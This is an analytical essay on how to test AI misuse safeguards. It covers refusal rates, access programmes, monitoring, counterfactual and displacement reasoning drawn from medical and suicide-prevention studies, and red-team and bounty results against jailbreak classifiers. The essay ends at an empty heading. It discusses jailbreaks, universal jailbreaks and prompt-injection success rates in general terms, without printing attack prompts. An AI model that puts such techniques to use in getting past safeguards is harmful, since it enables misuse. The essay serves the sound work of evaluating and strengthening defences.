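# Testing safeguards against AI misuse when the causes of misuse are poorly understood

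## Misuse safeguards and what it means for one to work

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop or deter people from using an AI system to cause harm. Most of these systems are general-purpose, such as chatbots and coding agents, and can draft a phishing email as easily as a cover letter. Their developers rely on three kinds of safeguard. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Access control limits who may use a system or one of its capabilities, using identity checks, paid tiers, vetted programmes or regional blocks. Monitoring uses software or people to review requests, outputs or accounts, and the developer may then block a reply, suspend an account or report its owner.

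Developers usually stack these measures so that one may catch what another misses, but how much harm the stack prevents is uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed research in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, with feedback from experts from 30 countries, and found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. They attribute these gaps partly to the pace of releases, which leaves little time to test a safeguard under realistic conditions. They also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

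### Three safeguards in use in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is unusually good at hacking, and refusal training is one of the safeguards against attackers using that skill. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). For these users, the model declines a wider range of requests that could help either attackers or defenders.

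OpenAI also controls access through Daybreak, a programme that gives security professionals fuller use of its models' cyber capabilities. Before approving applicants, it weighs their identity, the intended use, the risk and what they could contribute to cybersecurity more broadly. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company's list of controls, which includes account security, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Approved users of its coding app, Codex, can then switch on reduced refusals for a request. Access control therefore determines who can reduce refusals, and testing access control or refusals alone would miss this interaction.

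Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened in public beta on 23 November 2026, is an example of monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a rolling window of a business customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or the use of stolen credentials. The customer's own staff review the flags, and the customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage. The window matters because an offender can split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

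### From intention to harm

Each of these safeguards acts at some point in a chain of events. A person forms an aim, such as stealing money from a company. They choose a tool, which may be an AI system, a search engine or a criminal forum, and make a request. The tool may or may not help. The person then attempts the act, and the attempt causes harm or fails. The table shows where each safeguard acts in this chain and which kinds of measurement cover each link.

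| Link in the chain | Safeguards that act on it | Measurements that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Forms an aim | Any of the three, if the prospect of failure or exposure deters | Very few; interviews and criminal forums give glimpses |
| Chooses a tool | Access control | Studies of natural variation in access |
| Makes a request | Access control; monitoring, where a suspension cuts off later requests | Misuse records; field experiments on live services |
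| Gets help or not | Refusal training; monitoring that blocks replies | Red teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard); tests on labelled requests |
| Attempts the act | Monitoring, if a report reaches someone who can step in | Randomised trials with participants, usually on a harmless substitute task |
| Causes harm | None directly; the victim's own defences | Records of crimes, incidents and losses |

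Much of the evidence that is easy to collect concerns the middle of the table. OpenAI's 91.5% covers only the link between a request and an answer, not how many offenders would have asked or what the refused ones did next. A randomised trial covers later links, but the researchers give participants both their aim and their tool, so it does not test the first two links.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates these kinds of evidence by considering, for any system and malicious use, whether the system can do the task at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use). A 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, which the paper discusses, shows the difference between the first two. Students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them, and the result drew attention from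 policymakers. The exercise established plausibility but did not compare the chatbot with a search engine, and later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. The comparison is decisive for judging a safeguard, because refusing every harmful request prevents no harm if the model adds nothing to what an offender can find elsewhere.

People often use a technology differently from how analysts expected. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US officials in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. The officials had the wrong threat model, meaning the wrong account of who might misuse a technology, by what steps and for what purpose. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from a British government body, recommends that developers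 turn their usage policies into explicit requirements for safeguards and name the threat actors and assumptions behind those requirements. It is disputed whether useful testing requires a threat model first, but the threat model plainly affects what to measure. If terrorists use a chatbot to plan the time and place of an attack, testing whether it refuses chemistry questions will miss that use.

A study of a safeguard can measure outcomes or proxies. The outcome is what the safeguard is meant to change, such as the number of successful intrusions or the money lost to fraud. Because serious outcomes are rare or hidden, most studies use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm. Blocked requests are a common proxy, but an ambiguous one, because the count rises both when the filter improves and when more offenders turn up. *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, a cybersecurity essay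 in Eurasia Review, gives an example of a proxy that does not track its outcome. In an incident that Microsoft described in November 2026, an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting data from a cloud service that protects secrets. A security team with a five-minute target for answering alarms could meet the target and still lose the data.

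### The safeguard effect

Suppose a developer adds a filter to its service and afterwards counts 300 cases of misuse in a month. To know what the filter achieved, one needs the number of cases in the same month, with the same users and the same news, had there been no filter. That unobserved state of affairs is the counterfactual. Write M₁ for misuse with the safeguard and M₀ for misuse without it. The safeguard effect is then

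effect = M₁ − M₀,

and a negative number means that the safeguard reduced misuse. If M₀ was 500, the filter prevented 200 cases; if it was 300, the filter did nothing. The month happens only once, so the developer can observe M₁ or M₀ but never both.

Researchers estimate how much misuse would have occurred without a safeguard by using a comparison group of users, places or periods that did not have it. This works to the extent that the two groups would have behaved alike if neither had had the safeguard. Assigning the safeguard at random is the most dependable way to make the groups comparable, because it does not systematically place more dishonest users in one group than in the other.

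Comparisons that lack this property can be badly misleading. The simplest compares misuse before and after a safeguard is introduced. Eurasia Review relays a statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September 2026, the month in which OpenAI released Astra with strengthened safeguards. The rise does not show that the safeguards failed, because attacks might have risen further without them. Comparing groups of users can also mislead. Members of Daybreak may well misuse OpenAI's models less than other customers do, but OpenAI picked them for their trustworthiness, so a low misuse rate among them would be weak evidence that the programme's controls reduce misuse.

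Two of Anthropic's models allow a fairer test. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, chiefly in the cyber and biological domains. A tester who sends the same harmful requests to both can attribute any difference in their answers to those safeguards, at least for those requests. The two figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol don't support this inference because the models differ in much besides their refusal training. The same reasoning doesn't extend to recorded misuse of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic offers Fable more widely because of its added safeguards, so the two models have different users, and that alone could explain a difference in recorded misuse.

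### Why misuse is harder to measure than most things

Measuring the effect of any policy is difficult because no one can observe what would have happened without it. Misuse adds other difficulties because serious harm is rare and offenders hide, adapt, and can go elsewhere.

When attacks are rare, a period without any is weak evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose a kind of attack would happen twice a year on average without a safeguard and once a year with it. Halving the harm is a large effect, but if the attacks occur independently, the probability of a year with no attacks is about 14% without the safeguard and about 37% with it. A developer who sees such a year has learned a little, but cannot claim that the safeguard is the reason. Catastrophic harms may never have happened at all, so there are almost no cases to count, and the evidence has to come from proxies.

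Offenders often hide what they do, which distorts the record of misuse. Anthropic reports that some use credentials stolen from business customers, so their traffic appears to come from a legitimate company. Goldstein and Sastry point out that conclusions drawn from detected cases will be biased if undetected cases differ systematically, and that collecting more of the same records may not help. A safeguard can also change the detection rate. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a service and the developer catches 10% of them, recording 100 cases. A better monitor then deters 400 of the offenders and catches 40% of the remaining 600, recording 240 cases. A reader of the developer's statistics would conclude that misuse had more than doubled, although it had fallen by 40%.

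Adaptation means that users change their behaviour to get round a safeguard, so any measurement of the safeguard's effectiveness can go out of date. The simplest form is to try again. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals (100% minus OpenAI's 91.5%), ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Astra, because real attempts are not independent and an answer that gets through may be of little use to the attacker. Bengio and colleagues report a similar figure for prompt injection, the use of inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards. Success rates had been falling slightly, but attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. One study in their review crowd-sourced such attacks and collected over 60,000 successful ones. The AI Security Institute accordingly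 asks developers to plan for regular reassessment, and it has a separate category, maintenance safeguards, for measures that keep other safeguards effective over time.

Displacement is misuse that moves to another tool, place or method after a safeguard is introduced. Offenders already use several tools side by side. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by GAO, the auditing office of the United States Congress, describes an attacker with little skill who used multiple commercial AI services in one widespread campaign in February 2026. Offenders can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify outside the developer's control. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that limits on Daybreak leave defenders worse off than attackers who run open-weight models with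 the guardrails removed.

Displacement can greatly reduce a safeguard's overall effect. In an invented example, offenders get harmful help 1,000 times a month, 400 times from service A and 600 times from all other tools together. Service A introduces a safeguard that cuts successful misuse there by 80%, from 400 cases to 80. Of the 320 cases stopped at A, 240 move to other tools, and in the other 80 the offender gives up. Total successful misuse therefore falls by only 8%, from 1,000 cases to 920.

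| Successful misuse per month | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Service A | 400 | 80 |
| All other tools | 600 | 840 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 |

The developer of service A can truthfully report a cut of 80%, while misuse as a whole has fallen by 8%. In general the proportional fall in the total is

(share of misuse on the service) × (cut on the service) × (share of prevented cases that do not move),

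here 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08. If nobody moved, the same safeguard would cut the total by 32%; if everyone moved and succeeded, it would cut nothing. The share that moves has to come from watching what offenders do when a tool closes to them, as researchers could when AI image tools and deepfake sites came under restriction.

Displacement can also spoil the comparison group. A researcher who used the other tools as the group without the safeguard would see misuse fall by 320 on service A and rise by 240 on those tools. The researcher might mistake the difference of 560 for the safeguard's effect, but the true reduction is 80 (320 minus 240). A sound comparison group must be one that blocked offenders can't move to, which is hard to arrange when anyone can open another service in a browser tab.

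Counting cases leaves out the quality of the help. An offender who ends up with a weaker tool may do less damage, in which case harm falls by more than 8%. How much more depends on how good the substitutes are. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025, and that the gap was shrinking.

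## Testing results when the causes of misuse are poorly understood

Nobody can yet say in detail why some people misuse AI systems, or how they respond when a safeguard gets in their way. A developer can compare outcomes with and without a safeguard and leave the explanation for later, or it can write a threat model first and derive its tests from that. Supporters of starting with outcomes draw on medicine and public health, where researchers have shown that some measures save lives even though nobody could yet fully explain why, and that others kill people despite a convincing rationale.

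The statistical argument for starting with outcomes is short. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, set it out before criticising the uses people make of it. Let βᵢ be the effect of a measure on person i, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher can still subtract the average outcome of an untreated group from that of a treated group:

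difference = average of βᵢ + (S₁ − S₀).

Here S₁ and S₀ are the average contributions of all other causes of the outcome in the treated and untreated groups. If the researcher assigns people at random, and only the measure makes the groups differ afterwards, S₁ − S₀ would average zero over many repetitions of the trial, even if the researcher doesn't know what the other causes are. Chance leaves some imbalance in any single trial, but this tends to shrink as the sample grows. A developer could therefore estimate how an identity check affects misuse of its service by switching the check on for a random half of new accounts, without knowing why people misuse the service.

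### The CAST trial

Heart attacks often leave patients with extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these beats can turn into a fatal rhythm. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial compared two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, with a placebo in 1,498 patients. All had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress.

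NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs early. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they then tested a third drug, ethmozine, and stopped that trial too because more patients were dying on the drug.

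CAST did not establish how the drugs killed, but doctors did not need to know this to stop prescribing them to such patients. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats as intended, so a trial that counted only extra beats would have favoured them. Refusal rates can mislead in the same way. If a model refuses more requests and some of the refused users move to an unrestricted model that helps them more, a study that counts only refusals will record an improvement while harm rises.

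Philosophers of medicine usually take CAST to show that statistical evidence is superior to reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that Holman disagrees. He attributes much of the episode to drug companies' influence and denies that it favours either kind of evidence. Holman's view has some merit, because safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, particularly in patients with heart disease, and a fuller account of the mechanism might have alerted people to the danger. But people who rely on a causal account seldom know what it omits, and in this case the question was settled only by counting deaths.

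### Domestic gas and paracetamol packs

British household gas used to be made from coal and contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. England and Wales recorded 27,150 suicides between 1960 and 1964, and gas accounted for 42.3% of those by men and 45.0% of those by women, according to figures published by the medical officer of health for Kensington & Chelsea Borough. Suppliers removed the carbon monoxide over the following years. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, reports that gas suicides in England and Wales fell by 85% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and suicides by all methods fell by 33%.

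Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas supply fell. He argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such changes. The study was not randomised, but the timing and size of the decline in suicides make the change in the gas supply a convincing cause. The finding did not depend on a theory of why people become suicidal, and Kreitman left its psychological meaning open.

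How many people switched to other methods is less certain. If gas accounted for about 43% of suicides and nobody had switched, an 85% cut in gas suicides would have lowered the total by about 37%. The actual fall of 33% implies that a rise in other methods offset only about a tenth of the reduction. But the same review estimates that suicides by other methods rose by 28% after detoxification in England and Wales, which would mean an offset closer to two-fifths. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 95% between 1962 and 1975, but the total fell by only 10% because a rise in other methods offset about three-quarters of the reduction.

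Some of that rise may not be displacement. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicide by other methods closely tracked unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. Some of the people who died by other methods in the 1970s may never have considered gas. Still, *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* goes too far in presenting the British case as having no compensating increase.

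Researchers disagree about whether limiting pack sizes reduced deaths from paracetamol, a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in overdose. In September 1998, the United Kingdom limited packs to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, point out that deaths in England and Wales fell from an average of 212 a year before the change to 154 afterwards. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found a sudden drop of 2.69 deaths per million, from a rate that had peaked at 8.8. But they also found that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had fallen in a similar way, and concluded that there was little evidence that the pack limits had caused the decline. Aspirin is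 a poor comparison because the government had restricted its packs too, but the limits did not apply to antidepressants, which were available only on prescription.

Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, compared deaths until the end of 2009 with a projection from the years before the law. They estimated 17 fewer deaths every three months, a 43% reduction, or 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years, according to HospiMedica's *Smaller Pack Sizes Reduce Paracetamol Deaths*. An estimate made this way includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, unless the researchers adjust for them.

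Some causal knowledge helps here. If smaller packs save lives by leaving fewer tablets within reach, overdoses should become smaller as well as less often fatal. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* reports that overdoses did become smaller in England and Wales, which supports Hawton's reading, but that researchers did not see these benefits in Scotland. Researchers need little theory for an outcome-first test when they control who gets the measure, but they need some to choose among possible comparisons after the fact.

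### The case for a threat model first

Death certificates made all of these studies possible. Officials register deaths from every cause, so researchers could notice harm they had not predicted, such as heart patients dying from their treatment. No comparable register of AI misuse exists. Advocates of starting with a threat model argue that testers must therefore decide in advance what to look for, and that only an account of the threat can guide that choice.

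Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests. If the threat is mass-produced spam, that may be a success, because the harm grows with the number of messages. If the threat is a weapon for which one good answer would be enough, a patient offender may need only a few dozen tries to get that answer. The threat model also determines who should do the testing. Students who spend an afternoon trying to break a filter are a fair stand-in for bored teenagers but a poor one for a well-funded criminal group. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, describe existing evaluations as a patchwork that is hard to connect to real decisions. They propose combining them in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

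The AI Security Institute builds its guidance on the same idea. Its paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, sets out five principles that a developer follows as steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyber attacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
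2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers from gaining access, and some keep the others effective. Protection against theft of the model itself falls outside the guidance.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The institute suggests red teaming of single safeguards and of the whole set, tests on existing collections of requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce some of the evidence or assess what the developer has produced.
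4. Plan to repeat the assessment regularly after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute sees value in letting relevant outsiders criticise this justification, and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

The fifth step, judging whether the evidence is sufficient, depends on the requirement stated in the first. The forms of evidence the institute names in its third step mostly show whether an attacker can obtain a harmful answer. The list is open-ended, but a developer could follow all five steps without learning whether misuse had fallen.

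A threat model can also be too vague or too narrow to guide testing. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how AI access changes human performance. They report that the threat models behind misuse studies are often under-specified, and that researchers have to limit a study to a few of the routes an offender might take. One interviewee warned that finding no effect on one route does not rule out the others. A developer that tests only the routes in its threat model will miss the others, much as American officials who worried about Soviet use of encryption overlooked its use by criminals.

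### Whether a result carries over

A tester who measures results without understanding their causes can correctly estimate an effect for the people in a trial, but the estimate may not hold for other people. Deaton and Cartwright attribute this to support factors, which are the conditions a cause needs to have an effect. For example, paying parents to take their children to a clinic cannot improve the children's health if there is no clinic. The average effect depends on how common the support factors are, so it changes from place to place. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how conditional payments to families change school attendance, ranging from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

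Suppose an identity check stops 60% of casual offenders and 5% of determined ones. In a trial where 90% of offenders are casual, it stops 54.5% of all offenders. On another service where only 30% are casual, it stops 21.5%. The trial figure would therefore overstate the check's effect on that service, even though it was correct for the trial.

A researcher who knew how each type of offender responded, and how common each type was elsewhere, could recalculate the average for the new place. But this works only if the researcher has measured every support factor that matters and the same causal relations hold in both places. Judging whether they hold requires knowledge of causes that the researcher did not need for the original randomised test.

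Repeating a test does not remove the difficulty. Deaton and Cartwright use Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns from long experience to expect food when the farmer arrives, until one morning he wrings its neck. They say a randomised trial would have led the chicken to the same conclusion, because its mistake was not understanding why the farmer fed it. Similarly, if nobody knows why attackers have failed to get past a filter, it may stop working even after passing twelve monthly tests.

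Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley went further in 1997 and objected to the experimental method itself. TASO's *Realist evaluation*, a guide from a British higher-education research centre, summarises their view that comparing a treated group with a control group strips out the context that makes a measure work. In their words, "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts". An evaluator should therefore ask what works for whom and in what circumstances. The identity check might work because offenders fear that someone will trace them, or because the form is tedious. If it works through fear, it will fail where stolen identities are cheap, and if it works through tedium, it will fail against anyone who expects a large profit. An evaluator cannot tell which explanation is right from the average effect in one trial.

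The same objection applies to using the gas case to predict how offenders will behave. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* attributes limited substitution to the short duration of most suicidal crises, which may pass before a person finds another method. Someone who runs a fraud business isn't acting in a brief crisis and has time to look for another tool. The British figures show that displacement can be far from complete, but they give little reason to expect it to be small for AI misuse.

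Bonell and colleagues defend outcome testing against the claim that experiments have no place in social science, but agree that evaluators should also study how, why and for whom a measure works. A trial can address these questions as well as measure outcomes if its designers plan for it, for instance by randomising the identity check separately among new and long-standing accounts.

Researchers can also repeat a test in deliberately different settings. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of reviews, describes results from gas studies in 13 countries. Gas suicides fell in all 13, while suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. Removing the poison consistently reduced gas suicides, but displacement to other methods depended on local conditions. Repetition distinguished these two effects without a complete theory of either, though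 predicting displacement in another country would still require knowing what those conditions were.

A developer can also keep the test running by leaving a small random share of accounts without a new safeguard and comparing them with the rest, so that it notices if the effect fades. This suits frequent, limited harms such as spam. It is less suitable for rare catastrophes, because a catastrophe may be the first sign that the safeguard has stopped working, and leaving any accounts unprotected may be indefensible.

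The most modest response is to claim no more than the setting supports. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors sometimes extended CAST's result from survivors of heart attacks to people with different heart conditions, for whom the trial had no data. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues sees a similar mistake in AI studies. A trial measures how well people use a model now, but the people deciding whether to release it often want to know how well it will be used in a few years, after users have had practice.

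Some claims can be tested without extending the result to other people or settings. Deaton and Cartwright note that a single trial can refute a general statement, or prove that a measure can work somewhere. If a developer claims that nobody can get a certain kind of help from its model, any tester who gets it disproves the claim. Showing that real offenders will fail takes much more evidence.

### What every test has to specify

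A test has to specify an outcome, a population, a comparison and a time span, even if it assumes nothing about mechanisms. Without these, a number such as "misuse fell by 30%" is ambiguous. The table lists them for two of the cases above and for the invented identity check, along with the causal knowledge that each test does not need.

| | Domestic gas | CAST | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Suicides by any method | Deaths from any cause | Confirmed misuse on any of the developer's services |
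| Population | England and Wales | Recent heart-attack patients with frequent extra beats | New accounts |
| Comparison | The years before the gas became safer | Placebo, assigned at random | New accounts without the check, chosen at random |
| Time span | 1962–63 to 1970–71 | Ten months on average | Six months |
| Not needed | Why people become suicidal | How the drugs kill | Why offenders misuse AI, or why the check deters them |

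These choices already require some knowledge. Someone had to realise that gas was a common means of suicide before anyone could study its removal. The developer in the last column has to know what misuse looks like in its own logs. This knowledge is a kind of threat model, but it has little detail, and the institute's example of a requirement to prevent malicious cyber attacks is hardly more detailed. Much of the disagreement over which comes first is about detailed threat models, which describe particular offenders and the steps they take.

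The breadth of the outcome largely determines how much of that account a tester needs. Counts of all deaths covered every way a heart drug might kill, including ways nobody had imagined, and counts of all suicides included people who switched methods. If the researchers had counted only extra heartbeats or only gas suicides, they would have needed a good theory to know what they were missing. But a broad outcome also includes unrelated cases, which add noise, so the study must be larger to detect the same effect.

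AI developers can rarely measure broad outcomes. The developer in the table can observe misuse on its own services but not what blocked users do elsewhere, so even a perfectly randomised trial would not measure any misuse that moved to other companies' tools.

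## Red teams, bounties and covert tests

A developer can use red teaming to find out how hard its own safeguards are to beat, although it cannot follow blocked users to other companies' tools. A bounty programme pays outsiders who defeat a safeguard. In a covert test, an official body attacks the safeguards without telling the developer in advance.

### How to build an attack test

The designer of an attack test has to decide who attacks, what access they have, how long they get, what they earn and what counts as success. A claim that a safeguard withstood the attacks means little without these details.

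Skilled attackers with generous access find more weaknesses for a developer to repair. Testing from an ordinary customer account better shows what an offender would face, including the risk that the developer suspends the account. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The team used this access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version.

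The same exercise shows why testers need enough time. The team found two security flaws and at first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit either. After further analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time. If the test had ended before that analysis, the team would have recorded both flaws as harmless. The exercise tested a product's security against hijacking rather than a safeguard against misuse by customers, but a misuse test that stops too soon can also lead testers to dismiss a real weakness.

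The definition of success can change the result as much as the attackers' skill. A jailbreak may produce a vague or wrong answer, and if testers count any answer as a success, the safeguard will look weaker than it is. If they require a complete and accurate answer to every question on a list, they may miss a single answer that would be enough for an offender. Many developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a field, because an offender with one does not need to start again for each question.

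Rewards also affect what attackers work on. A prize for the first universal jailbreak encourages people to look for one, but it gives them little reason to report a partial success, and they may give up if they think someone else is ahead. A developer that pays only for universal jailbreaks and receives none has therefore learned little about smaller failures. If the developer instead pays for every successful prompt, testers can earn more by submitting variations on a known flaw than by looking for a new one.

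### Effort to first success

Almost any safeguard fails if skilled people attack it for long enough, so a pass or a fail often depends more on the length of the test than on the safeguard. The effort attackers needed is more informative. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. Both models failed, but the later one took about 40 times as long to break.

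A time like this needs a description of the attacker beside it, because work that takes an expert seven hours might take a beginner months. The test also needs to be repeated, because a single result gives only a rough estimate of the average time to success. If the chance of success is the same in every hour and one team breaks a safeguard after ten hours, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 2.7 to 395 hours. Testing with several independent teams would narrow the range considerably.

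If a red team runs out of time after 40 hours without succeeding, the developer should record its time to first success as "more than 40 hours". Dropping such teams from the average would make the safeguard look weaker than it is, and recording their result as "unbreakable" would make it look far stronger.

The first success usually takes the most effort. An attacker who has spent seven hours finding a universal jailbreak may need only minutes to use it on the next request, until the developer notices and fixes the flaw. Effort to first success therefore measures how hard the safeguards are to break, but not how long the jailbreak keeps working, which depends on monitoring and on how quickly the developer responds.

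### Bounties for breaking Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter what users send to a model and what it replies. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a bounty programme in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one that got the model to answer all ten of the programme's forbidden questions.

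This was a demanding standard for attackers, and some participants got answers to some of the questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a version that raised refusals on Anthropic's live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They tested that version with automated attacks, so the 3,000 hours of human red teaming apply to a stricter system than the one that was practical to deploy.

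In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of the system with eight levels, each a forbidden question. According to the company, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier exercise had produced no universal jailbreak, but the two differed in their questions, rules and participants, so one participant's success does not measure a change in the system's strength.

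*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes the 2026 successor, which screens all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of live traffic. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none obtained answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. But Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Whether the system passed therefore depends on whether a single high-risk vulnerability counts as a failure.

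In the Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), analysts who had tried one jailbreak strategy on three popular platforms judged with moderate confidence that models were unlikely to become much safer while staying fully useful to legitimate users. Between its two generations of classifiers, Anthropic reduced refusals of legitimate requests and still kept attackers from finding a universal jailbreak. This is some evidence against the analysts' forecast, although the classifiers cover a narrow range of weapons-related requests, which are easier to separate from ordinary use than, say, questions about a public building. Labelled requests are a better way to measure how many harmful requests such filters catch and how many legitimate ones they block.

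### What a null result rules out

Suppose attackers make n independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation is already close at 30 attempts, where it gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%.

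| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with the result | Successes this would allow in 10,000 further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |

The true rate may be far below this upper bound. But a developer would need about three million independent attempts, all of them failures, to support the claim that fewer than one in a million succeeds.

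Applying the formula to a bounty requires deciding what counts as an attempt. If each of the 183 participants in the first programme counts as one attempt, the bound is about 1.6%, so up to 16 of every 1,000 similar people might find a universal jailbreak given similar time. If each hour counts as an attempt, the result is compatible with one success per 1,000 hours of work. For the successor programme, counting each of the 198,000 prompts would give a reassuringly low ceiling of about 0.0015% for a universal jailbreak, but this is the least credible of the three figures.

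Prompts from one tester are not independent. Someone with a poor idea may try it in a hundred versions, and as evidence, those failures are closer to one independent failure than to a hundred. If 100 testers make 30 attempts each and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.1% when counting attempts and 3% when counting testers. The 3% figure is safer, but it still assumes that the testers did not copy each other's ideas.

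The assumption of a constant success rate fails when attackers learn as they work. Suppose nobody can beat a certain filter in less than 20 hours, because it takes that long to understand how it responds. A bounty in which 300 people each spend ten hours would produce 3,000 hours of failure, but a single offender who spends 40 hours might well succeed. The figure that matters here is the longest time any one person spent, which the total number of hours doesn't show.

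Sharing is worse for the formula, because many people can reuse one person's success. If one person in 10,000 finds a method and posts it online, the success rate measured by the bounty no longer applies to the other 9,999. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the crowd-sourced competition sent 1.8 million attacks, of which over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. But attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so an attacker who starts with the successful ones can expect to do much better than 3%.

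Bounty participants are also not a sample of offenders. Many are more skilled, and they can earn money legally from a success. Offenders may have more time, stolen accounts and a larger financial motive. The 3/n rule does not apply to people unlike the participants, however large n is.

### The GAO covert test of four chatbots

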